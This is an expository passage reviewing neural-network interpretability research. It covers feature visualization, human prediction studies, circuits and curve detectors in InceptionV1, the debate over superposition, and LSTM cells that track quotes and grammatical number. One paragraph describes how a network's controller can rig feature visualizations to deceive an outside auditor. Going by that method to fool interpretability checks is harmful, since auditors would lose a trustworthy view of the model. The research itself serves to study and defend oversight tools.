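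### Photographs, preferred images and maps of important pixels

The main argument for synthesis is that it can help separate what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it in photographs. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so a set of dog photographs may not reveal which of the two excites a unit. A program that maximises the activation need not draw the face if the eyes are enough. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that synthesis also works without the network's training images, which outsiders may not have. But photographs can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately, whereas a preferred image shows only an extreme.

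A map of important pixels, or saliency map, answers a different question, namely which parts of one particular photograph affected the network's answer. Simonyan and colleagues presented such a map in the same 2013 paper. For a grey photograph I and a class score S, the value of the map at row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = |∂S/∂Iᵢⱼ|.

A saliency map uses the gradient once, to mark pixels in an existing photograph, and so gives a post-hoc explanation of one decision. Feature visualization follows the gradient for many steps to synthesise a new image. This preferred image is supposed to show what a unit does in general.

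### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

If a picture explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), with 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. Participants saw reference images for a channel, either synthetic images or the photographs that activated it most and least, and then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

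Synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, against 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. The result for channels is encouraging for the method, since it suggests that the published pictures were not unusually easy to interpret.

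Photographs have an advantage in this test because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but their test does not isolate the supposed strength of synthetic images, which is separating the features that excite a unit from those that only appear alongside them.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well synthesised images help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a greyish square of average colour covering a different area. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. The participants, 323 online workers and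 two of the researchers, had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

| Test | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strongest image only | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered areas | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

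In the covering test, synthetic images helped no more than photographs, and both were only slightly better than no images. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, regardless of the unit, scored 63%. The two researchers who took the test scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so carelessness does not explain the result. However, the square had a fixed size and may have been too coarse to separate closely spaced features such as an eye and the face around it. The experiment shows no causal advantage for synthetic images at that scale, but it does not show whether they help with finer distinctions.

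### Newer and larger vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared GoogLeNet, a 2014 network with 6.8 million weights, with eight other models. The largest had 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. The researchers drew 84 random units from each model, and at least 63 people per model did the task of choosing between two photographs. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every model. Synthetic references led to lower scores on every model tested with them. They helped more with a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes than with an ordinary network of the same design, but still less than photographs did.

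These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the models, the researchers also tested photographs with slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned what kind of image activates a unit most strongly, but could predict little about its other responses. Zhou and colleagues had run into the same problem with the "horse detector" that became a brown detector at a lower threshold.

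A control experiment in 2026 showed that even the 80% score overstated how much participants had learned from the strongly activating photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced those photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Guessing would have produced a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating references let them rule out a wrong answer. With the strongly activating photographs, they had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, so the transformer had the larger gain over its baseline. The small differences between models in 2023 are therefore hard to interpret. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is better supported,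 because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed only a single strongly activating image.

Colin and colleagues then gave 377 people tasks that they could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary. They compared six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a model trained on labelled images scored 86, and four general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80.

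The gap was between models of equal size with different training, and a smaller model trained on labels scored 80.3, below its larger relative, so the results do not support the premise that size itself makes networks harder to read. A model's performance on other visual tasks did not predict how readable it was, although with only six models the study could have missed a moderate relationship. People felt most confident describing features of DINOv2, which came last on the clicking task. Participants always saw a synthetic image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the results do not show how much the synthetic image contributed.

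### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its preferred images show almost anything. They built a small circuit that detects whether an input is synthetic, and passes on the activation of InceptionV1's "feather" unit for photographs and of a doughnut unit for synthetic images. Since feature visualization starts from noise and never passes through a real photograph, the circuit's preferred image is a doughnut, even though it responds to feathers in photographs. Applying this method to the whole last layer reduced accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, the researchers gave all 512 units of a layer nearly the same preferred image without changing accuracy. A company could use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor.

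Geirhos and colleagues also examined an InceptionV1 that had not been manipulated. If a preferred image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats. They compared the two sets of activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

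Some difference in early layers would be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture. But the mismatch extended into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, which is more worrying because the picture may excite the final unit through a pattern of activity in earlier layers that photographs rarely produce. The test covered only the last layer's class units, whose meaning is known in advance, so it does not show how often pictures of intermediate units have the same fault.

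Geirhos and colleagues also proved a mathematical limit on predicting a unit's activation from such images. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a person knows one image that produces 10 and one that produces 0. If they guess 5 for every other image, they will never be off by more than 5. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network can always have the same two extremes but respond very differently to other images. The two images also cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will fall in the upper or lower half of the range.

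The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every possible network. Synthetic images may be much more reliable for the networks people train, and in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, one such image was enough to raise accuracy above chance. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that top-activating photographs have the same limitation.

### Pictures as hypotheses

Olah and colleagues, who helped develop feature visualization, wrote that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own, and they used photographs to check what the synthetic images suggested. For one unit, the first image contained eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit was responding to fur. The photographs that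 activated it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. The same technique revealed units with mixed responses, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

On this view, poor results in prediction tests are a reason to check the pictures rather than stop making them. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and advise combining it with other methods.

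Recent work supports this more modest role. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, where neuroscientists already know what some regions respond to. For a region that responds to faces, repeated runs consistently produced face-like images, although the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied the method to a feature in an image generator at three stages of generation. At two stages it produced human figures, matching the images that activated the feature, but at the third it produced plain, uninformative images.

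Activation atlases provided a stronger test, because researchers used them to predict a network's mistakes. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million photographs through InceptionV1. For each photograph, they recorded the activations of a whole layer at one random position, which gave a list of several hundred numbers. A program arranged the lists on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and synthesised an image for each average. The resulting atlas shows the combinations of units that the network commonly uses, with animal heads in one area and fruit in another.

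When Carter and colleagues compared the parts of an atlas that supported "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed a picture in the shark part that looked like both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that a baseball might make the network mistake a whale for a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

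They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the answer to the predicted class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover up the original object. These rates come from patches the researchers had selected, in one network, and many comparisons between classes suggested no useful patch. Patches optimised by a program to fool a network work far more reliably, but people found these by looking at pictures of a network's inner activity, predicting a mistake that nobody had thought to look for, and confirming it by experiment.

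## Circuits: reading what a unit computes from its weights

A label or a preferred image describes what makes a unit respond, but not how the network produces the response. That explanation has to come from the weights. If a researcher knows that a unit in an earlier layer detects wheels, a large positive weight from it to a later unit means that wheels count towards whatever the later unit detects.

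Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the word "circuit" for a group of units together with the weights that connect them. The essay appeared in March 2020, but Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, had begun explaining the units of InceptionV1 through their weights in 2018, and presented the main ideas in a talk in 2019. The essay makes three claims:

1. Features are the basic elements of a neural network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, and often a single unit.
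2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study as rigorously as the features themselves.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, but his third was badly wrong. How much a finding about InceptionV1 reveals about other networks depends on whether the third claim about networks is true.

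### Cars and dog heads

In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. One unit in layer 4c of InceptionV1, a little past the middle of the network, responds to cars. Window detectors excite it at the top of the grid and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom, so it responds most when windows appear above wheels.

A simplified, invented example shows what we can learn from the weights beyond the label "car". Suppose the grid has only two cells, top and bottom. The weights from the window detector are 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and those from the wheel detector are −1 at the top and 1 at the bottom. An upright car with a window activation of 3 at the top and a wheel activation of 3 at the bottom gives 3 + 3 = 6. The same car overturned gives −6, which the unit turns into 0. A scrapyard where both detectors have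 an activation of 3 in both cells gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 0. Neither zero could be predicted from the unit's top photographs alone, because they all show upright cars.

A larger circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dog heads facing left or right. It has a pathway for each direction, and the two pathways mirror each other. They inhibit each other at each step, and units further up respond to both directions. In units that detect a head with a neck, the weights require the head to be on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had not produced something much cruder, such as a unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

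### The evidence on curve detectors

Researchers can test curve detectors more strictly than car or dog detectors, because they can draw as many curves as an experiment needs. Ten units in layer 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to understand these units in a week but spent months on them. They did their most laborious experiments on only one, unit 379.

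Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The images covered every level of activation. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, and the categories separated well by activation. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly. Because strong activations are very rare, a simple count of images reveals little about how the unit behaves when it activates strongly.

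The researchers therefore multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs, so that two images that produce an activation of 500 count as much as 100 images that produce 10. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activation, which is lower than the name "curve detector" suggests. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire.

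The researchers had some evidence for this explanation. Each lower unit i adds exactly wᵢaᵢ to the unit's value before the fixed function. When they made pictures of these contributions, they found faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had classed as unrelated. The same method addressed a concern about the top photographs, many of which showed clocks, by showing that the unit was responding to the clocks' curved edges.

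Drawn curves gave a clearer result. The researchers varied orientation and radius separately, and the drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. To test whether the unit responded to any shape with the right orientation, they drew angles and gradually rounded them. The response grew as the angles became more like curves.

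The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" therefore describes the unit's general behaviour well but is little help in predicting its exact activation on a given image.

The researchers made tuning plots, which show how a response varies with one property, by rotating photographs that excited one of the ten units. Each unit's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the response of the unit with the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. The ten units left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Other units that respond to two orientations at once help to fill these gaps.

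The weights explain this behaviour. Layer 3a, just below 3b, contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues looked at the five-by-five grid of weights from one of these to a 3b unit with the same orientation and found that the large positive weights form a curve, with small or negative weights around it. The 3b unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the 3b unit.

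The account leaves out many small weights whose role the researchers did not understand. It also treats two successive steps of the network as one, ignoring a point where the network sets negative values to zero. Either omission could hide something important. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested the account by using it to build curve detectors, setting every weight by hand. Their artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations.

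The working copy is the most convincing result on any single group of units in the early work, since a seriously mistaken account of the units would be unlikely to produce one. It does not rule out a rare second function, because a copy can match the original units on curves and differ from them on images nobody tested. But it meets the standard of evidence from mechanism.

### Recurrence in other networks

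The evidence for the third claim was much thinner. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, a 50-layer ResNet and InceptionV1, and found some of the same low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They also found a second family of units in the same four networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these units, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Network Dissection could not have found them because its list of concepts did not include this pattern.

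Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies had found units in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but units that compute very different things can also be correlated. A detector of fur texture and a detector of whole dogs, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. A proper test would identify the same features over several layers of several networks and check whether the weights between them also match. The researchers had not yet done this, so they had examples of recurring features but hardly any evidence of recurring circuits.

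The examples are also the easiest cases for the claim that different networks learn similar units. All of these networks are convolutional and learned from photographs, and almost any such network will benefit from finding edges and curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that researchers had already found curve detectors in animals' visual cortex. The results of Network Dissection suggest less uniformity in higher layers, where units depended heavily on the training task. The claim is reasonable for the early layers of image networks and largely untested beyond them.

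### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some units were hard to analyze this way. The standard example became unit 55 in layer 4e, which *Feature Visualization* had described in 2017 as responding to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues insisted that the unit responded separately to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and "not some subtle shared feature". They called such neurons polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, so a researcher cannot read it as "wheels count towards cars".

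The car detector in layer 4c is a clue to why a network might have such neurons. It detects cars cleanly, but the next layer has no clean car detector. Olah and colleagues found that the car unit instead feeds several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. They reasoned that since the network had already separated cars from dogs, it must gain something by mixing them again. Their explanation was superposition, in which the network gives concepts overlapping directions so that it needs fewer neurons.

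Two units are enough for an invented example with three concepts. Let a poodle activate only the first unit, a beagle only the second, and a car both. As pairs of activations, the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both units are polysemantic, but three units in the next layer can still separate the concepts by computing

- poodle = a₁ − a₂
- beagle = a₂ − a₁
- car = a₁ + a₂ − 1

and replacing negative results with zero.

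| Picture contains | a₁ | a₂ | Poodle | Beagle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poodle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A beagle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A poodle and a beagle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works unless the two dogs appear together, in which case the next layer detects a car and no dogs. Superposition is therefore better suited to concepts that rarely occur together. It also works better in large layers. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and so interfere only slightly, grows exponentially with n.

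A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other causes. The simplest is a rotation, like the one Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet's fifth layer, which can make every unit look mixed even when the layer has enough units to represent each concept separately. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would need to show that unrelated concepts share units and that later units separate them again, as in the last three columns of the table. *Zoom In* explained how later layers could recover the dogs, but did not identify units that do so.

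The difference between these explanations matters for the black-box view because, if superposition is common, single neurons are the wrong units to read. A researcher would first have to recover the hidden directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### Cammarata's re-reading

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that both famous examples had been mistakes. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 covered his case about unit 55 in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. According to that article, Cammarata's team changed how it synthesised preferred images so that the images would activate lower layers as real photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues had shown that ordinary preferred images often fail to do this. The team examined what lowers the unit's value most as well as what raises it.

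They concluded that the unit detects a pointed V shape that opens outwards. Foxes' faces, the fronts of cars, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. If so, the whiskers and fur in the old preferred images appeared because the training set was full of cats and dogs.

The "dog" units that receive the car signal have a similar explanation. Cammarata's team traced the signal through the network, switched off parts of the circuit, and concluded that these units detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. A car seen from the front fits this description as well as a dog does, but dogs dominated the preferred images because the network has so many units for dogs. The units' signal then continues into separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that nothing in later layers reads the supposed hidden combination,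 as the superposition account would require.

Superposition and Cammarata's account are different explanations of why unlike things share a neuron. In superposition, the things share a neuron because they rarely appear together, and any other rare combination would have worked nearly as well. Cammarata's explanation is that they have something in common, even if people have no everyday word for it. Cammarata calls the usual process recursive generalization, in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond during training to a related thing, and from there to another, until the first and last may have little in common.

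Cammarata's broadest evidence concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. Changing the architecture, but not the size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, so each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing what came before. If a shortage of neurons had made the old layer hard to interpret, a network of similar size should have had the same problem. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them interpretable at every size. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

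In another experiment, which 雷峰网 describes, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons became broader but stayed interpretable, although superposition had seemed to predict that they would be full of unrelated features. One neuron responded to curves and rings of every orientation, replacing the ten curve detectors of the original network.

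### How well the re-reading holds up

The squeezed layer is a weaker test of superposition than it looks. The original curve unit was active in 11% of cases. If ten features each occurred that often and independently, any one of them would occur with at least one other 65% of the time. If each occurred in only one case in a thousand, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Since superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, early visual features should be among the least likely to be stored that way. Not finding superposition in layer 3b is therefore little evidence about how higher layers store rarer concepts.

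The V-shape description has a different problem because it came after the examples it explains. "Pointed and opening outwards" could fit many pictures, and it fits cat legs, which were on the list in 2020, less obviously than it fits foxes. The round shapes that suppress the unit help somewhat, since they suggest a contrast missing from the old description. The tests used on the curve detectors would help more. Researchers could draw plain Vs with no fur or metal, vary the angle and measure the response, then check whether the weights from lower units also form a V.

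Cammarata's result also conflicts with earlier experiments on people. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of eight newer vision models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The results may differ partly because Cammarata's is about the last layer, where InceptionV1 was hardest to interpret, while the 2023 participants also saw units from other layers. The participants also had only about nine images to work from, while Cammarata could study the weights. But a 99% success rate depends on what counts as easy to interpret, and the earlier experiments at least measured that by whether people could predict something.

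A network with readable neurons may still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects transformers to use superposition in the running total between layers but not in the neurons, partly because using it everywhere would cause too much interference. If image networks with residual connections do the same, the change of design may have made the last layer's neurons easier to read by giving the network another place to put overlapping directions. Cammarata's comparison would look the same whether or not this happened.

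Chris Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier, *Media Monitor* reported. That seems too harsh for the car circuit, since Cammarata's team traced and ablated the units involved. The criticism is fairer to the general theory, which Cammarata also presents as a working hypothesis. DeepTech深科技 notes that superposition has its own theoretical and experimental support, which the new readings do not overturn.

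A result from early vision counts more directly against relying on single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the layers that Olah and colleagues had studied most closely and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps between the orientations of the known ones. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The original researchers had spent months on this family of units, so they probably did not miss the additional detectors through carelessness. These detectors were combinations of neurons, so a search through individual neurons could not have revealed them.

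Cammarata could reply with his finding, reported by 雷峰网, that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the neurons they were supposed to clarify. This suggests that the autoencoder can create a mixture as well as remove one. The concern is reasonable, because some interpretability methods readily find plausible structure in networks with random weights. Still, it is hard to see why an artefact would fill exactly the gaps in a family of curves. Most of the curve detectors are probably single neurons, and some are probably not. This fits Fong and Vedaldi's finding that combinations usually do somewhat better than the best single unit.

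The curve family's ten units are about 2% of the 480 in layer 3b, so even a complete account of them would cover very little of InceptionV1. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), a companion article by Olah and colleagues, sorts the units of the first five layers into families such as edge and texture detectors, but assigning a unit to a family takes much less evidence than rebuilding it by hand. The researchers wrote in *Zoom In* that they had only scratched the surface of a single vision model. They also chose their circuits partly because those circuits made good examples. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, where the computation is easiest to follow.

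The case for superposition in InceptionV1 rested on an even smaller sample. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that *Zoom In* presented, and Cammarata says he never saw another and knows of no other published example. If his reading is correct, researchers generalised from one circuit they had misunderstood, but that would not show that the rest of the network lacks superposition. To establish that, someone would have to search many circuits, chosen regardless of how tidy they look, for later units that separate unrelated concepts.

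## Memory cells: recurrent units that track quotes, line length and grammatical number

An image network receives the whole picture at once, but a recurrent network reads text piece by piece. Some recurrent units may therefore store information for later use, which no unit in InceptionV1 does. This function is also easier to check than detecting dog heads, because the rules for closing a quotation or matching a verb to its subject are exact.

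### How a cell holds a value

Most of the recurrent networks that researchers studied for this purpose were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). At each step t, an LSTM updates every memory cell by the rule

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.

Here cₜ₋₁ is the cell's old value and gₜ is a candidate for a new one, between −1 and 1. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old value survives, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. A third gate, oₜ, controls how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives:

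hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network recomputes the candidate and the gates at every step from the current input and the previous step's h values, using weights it learned in training.

It is easy to work out by hand how a cell could keep track of whether the text is inside a quotation:

| Text | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell afterwards |
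|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening quotation mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each character inside | 1 | 0 | any | 1 |
| Closing quotation mark | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

A recurrent unit can track quotations even if the same character opens and closes them, because its gates depend on the previous hidden state (h) as well as the current character, and the hidden state shows whether a quotation is already open.

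The same rule can count characters. Suppose each line break sets a cell to 1, and the forget gate then stays at 0.97 with the input gate shut. After n characters the cell's value is 0.97ⁿ, which is 0.34 after 35 characters and 0.12 after 70. If lines are about 70 characters long, a low value means a line break is due.

A forget gate of 0.97 would be too low to track long quotations, since the cell would retain only 0.0009 of its original value after 230 characters. To retain half, it would need a forget gate of about 0.997, or an input gate that repeatedly restores the value. So it was an open question whether ordinary training would find such precise settings.

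### Cells found by eye

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for such cells in LSTMs that predict the next character. They trained some networks on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then coloured each character of a passage by a cell's value as the network read it, and looked for patterns.

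One cell started each line at a high value and declined slowly until the next line break. Another was active inside quotations. In the networks trained on code, some cells switched on inside comments and strings, or inside the brackets after an "if", and one cell's value rose with the indentation. The networks learned to track these features without being given labels for them.

The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, longer than training could have directly taught it to track. To save computation, the training program traced each error back through only the previous 100 characters, so it could not adjust the weights in response to a quotation mark further back. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones, which would mean the network had learned something closer to a rule than to a list of familiar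 passages.

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" compared an LSTM with a statistical model that predicts each character from the previous 20. In *War and Peace*, where a line break comes about every 70 characters, the LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks. In Linux source code, it was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the matching opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew at distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank, so the network did retain information for longer than 20 characters.

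The comparison does not show that the readable cells were responsible. The researchers did not switch any of them off, so the line-length cell might have been one of many sources of the same information, or the network might have ignored it. They found some forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, but that threshold is too low to show that the cells kept information over long spans, since a gate held at exactly 0.9 would lose 90% of a cell's value within 22 characters. Most cells also showed no readable pattern. Karpathy estimated that about 5% did, but the paper gives no count. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) objected that work of this kind picks out the few units that are easy to interpret. In their networks, nearly every word changed nearly every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to a set of words.

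The cells are therefore good evidence that a trained network can contain a readable memory, and poor evidence about how it usually stores things.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, even when another noun comes in between. To predict "greet" in "The boys near the car greet the guy", a network has to keep track of the number of "boys" without being affected by "car". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues studied how an LSTM does this. The network had two layers of 650 units, and other researchers had trained it to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, without any special training in grammar.

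For each sentence, the researchers checked whether the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. This avoids the selection problem in the 2015 study because it starts with every unit's effect on behaviour rather than with a pattern that someone noticed. Units 776 and 988 stood out. In the table, "small" means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

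| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet … | 100% | small | small |
| The boys near the cars greet … | 99.0% | 78.3% | small |
| The boys near the car greet … | 92.0% | 48.0% | small |
| The boy near the cars greets … | 87.2% | small | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet … | 99.2% | 63.7% | small |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets … | 91.2% | small | 54.0% |
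| Sentences from ordinary text | 93.9% | 75.3% | small |

Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. No other unit consistently brought accuracy down to around chance (50%) on the harder sentences. Removing the singular unit had little effect on ordinary text, so a test that used only such text would have missed it.

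The gates behaved much as the hand-made example suggests. When a singular subject appeared, the singular unit's input gate opened and the cell took a strongly negative value. The input gate then closed, which kept the next noun out, while the forget gate stayed high until the verb. The unit's output weights to singular verbs were also negative, so the negative value raised the score of "greets". The plural unit did the same for plural subjects and plural verbs. The input gate departed slightly from the ideal by not closing completely on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

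The network still handled simple sentences after the ablations because it also stored number in a cruder way. The researchers found ten other units that recorded the number of the most recent noun. These are enough for "The boys greet", but after "The boys near the car" they indicate a singular because the most recent noun is "car". Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. These units are an example of the backups described in the first section, which can hide another unit's function from ablation.

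### What opens and closes the gates

The number units need a signal that the sentence has not yet reached its main verb. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict how many phrases were still open at each word from all the units. A small group of units received unusually large weights in this model, and removing the whole group reduced accuracy on most sentences with an intervening noun.

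Only one of these syntax units, number 1150, was clearly connected to the number units. Its activity rose between the subject and the main verb and dropped right after the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. It has exceptionally large positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally large negative weights to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, these weights push the number units to keep their value and block input from new nouns. When its activity turns negative after the main verb, the same weights push the number units to accept a new value.

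This evidence covers mechanism as well as intervention, but it has gaps. The researchers ablated the syntax units as a group and did not report the effect of removing unit 1150 alone. The other units in the group had no easily interpretable activity pattern. Together, the two number units, the ten short-range units and unit 1150 make up 1% of the network.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested whether the finding was specific to one network. They examined 20 Italian language models, 19 of which they had trained from different random starting points, and found number units with the same gate behaviour in 19 of the 20. Some models stored singular and plural as opposite signs in one cell rather than in two cells. Removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance on sentences with a plural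 subject and a singular noun before the verb. A few units also encoded grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives share with their nouns.

The follow-up predicted a failure from this mechanism. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", a reader has to remember the number of "boy" until "knows" and, in between, the number of "farmer" until "watches". A network with only one effective long-range memory should make the outer verb agree with its subject but fail on the inner one, even though the outer pair is further apart. If "farmer" is right next to "watches", the short-range units should be able to help with the inner pair.

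As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the Italian network chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one, but it stayed above chance on the outer verb. The network was also above chance on the inner verb when nothing separated that verb from its subject. Italian speakers who took a similar test also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance. For this narrow task, knowing the mechanism was enough to predict the network's behaviour, which is the standard of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues set.

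### How concentrated other properties are

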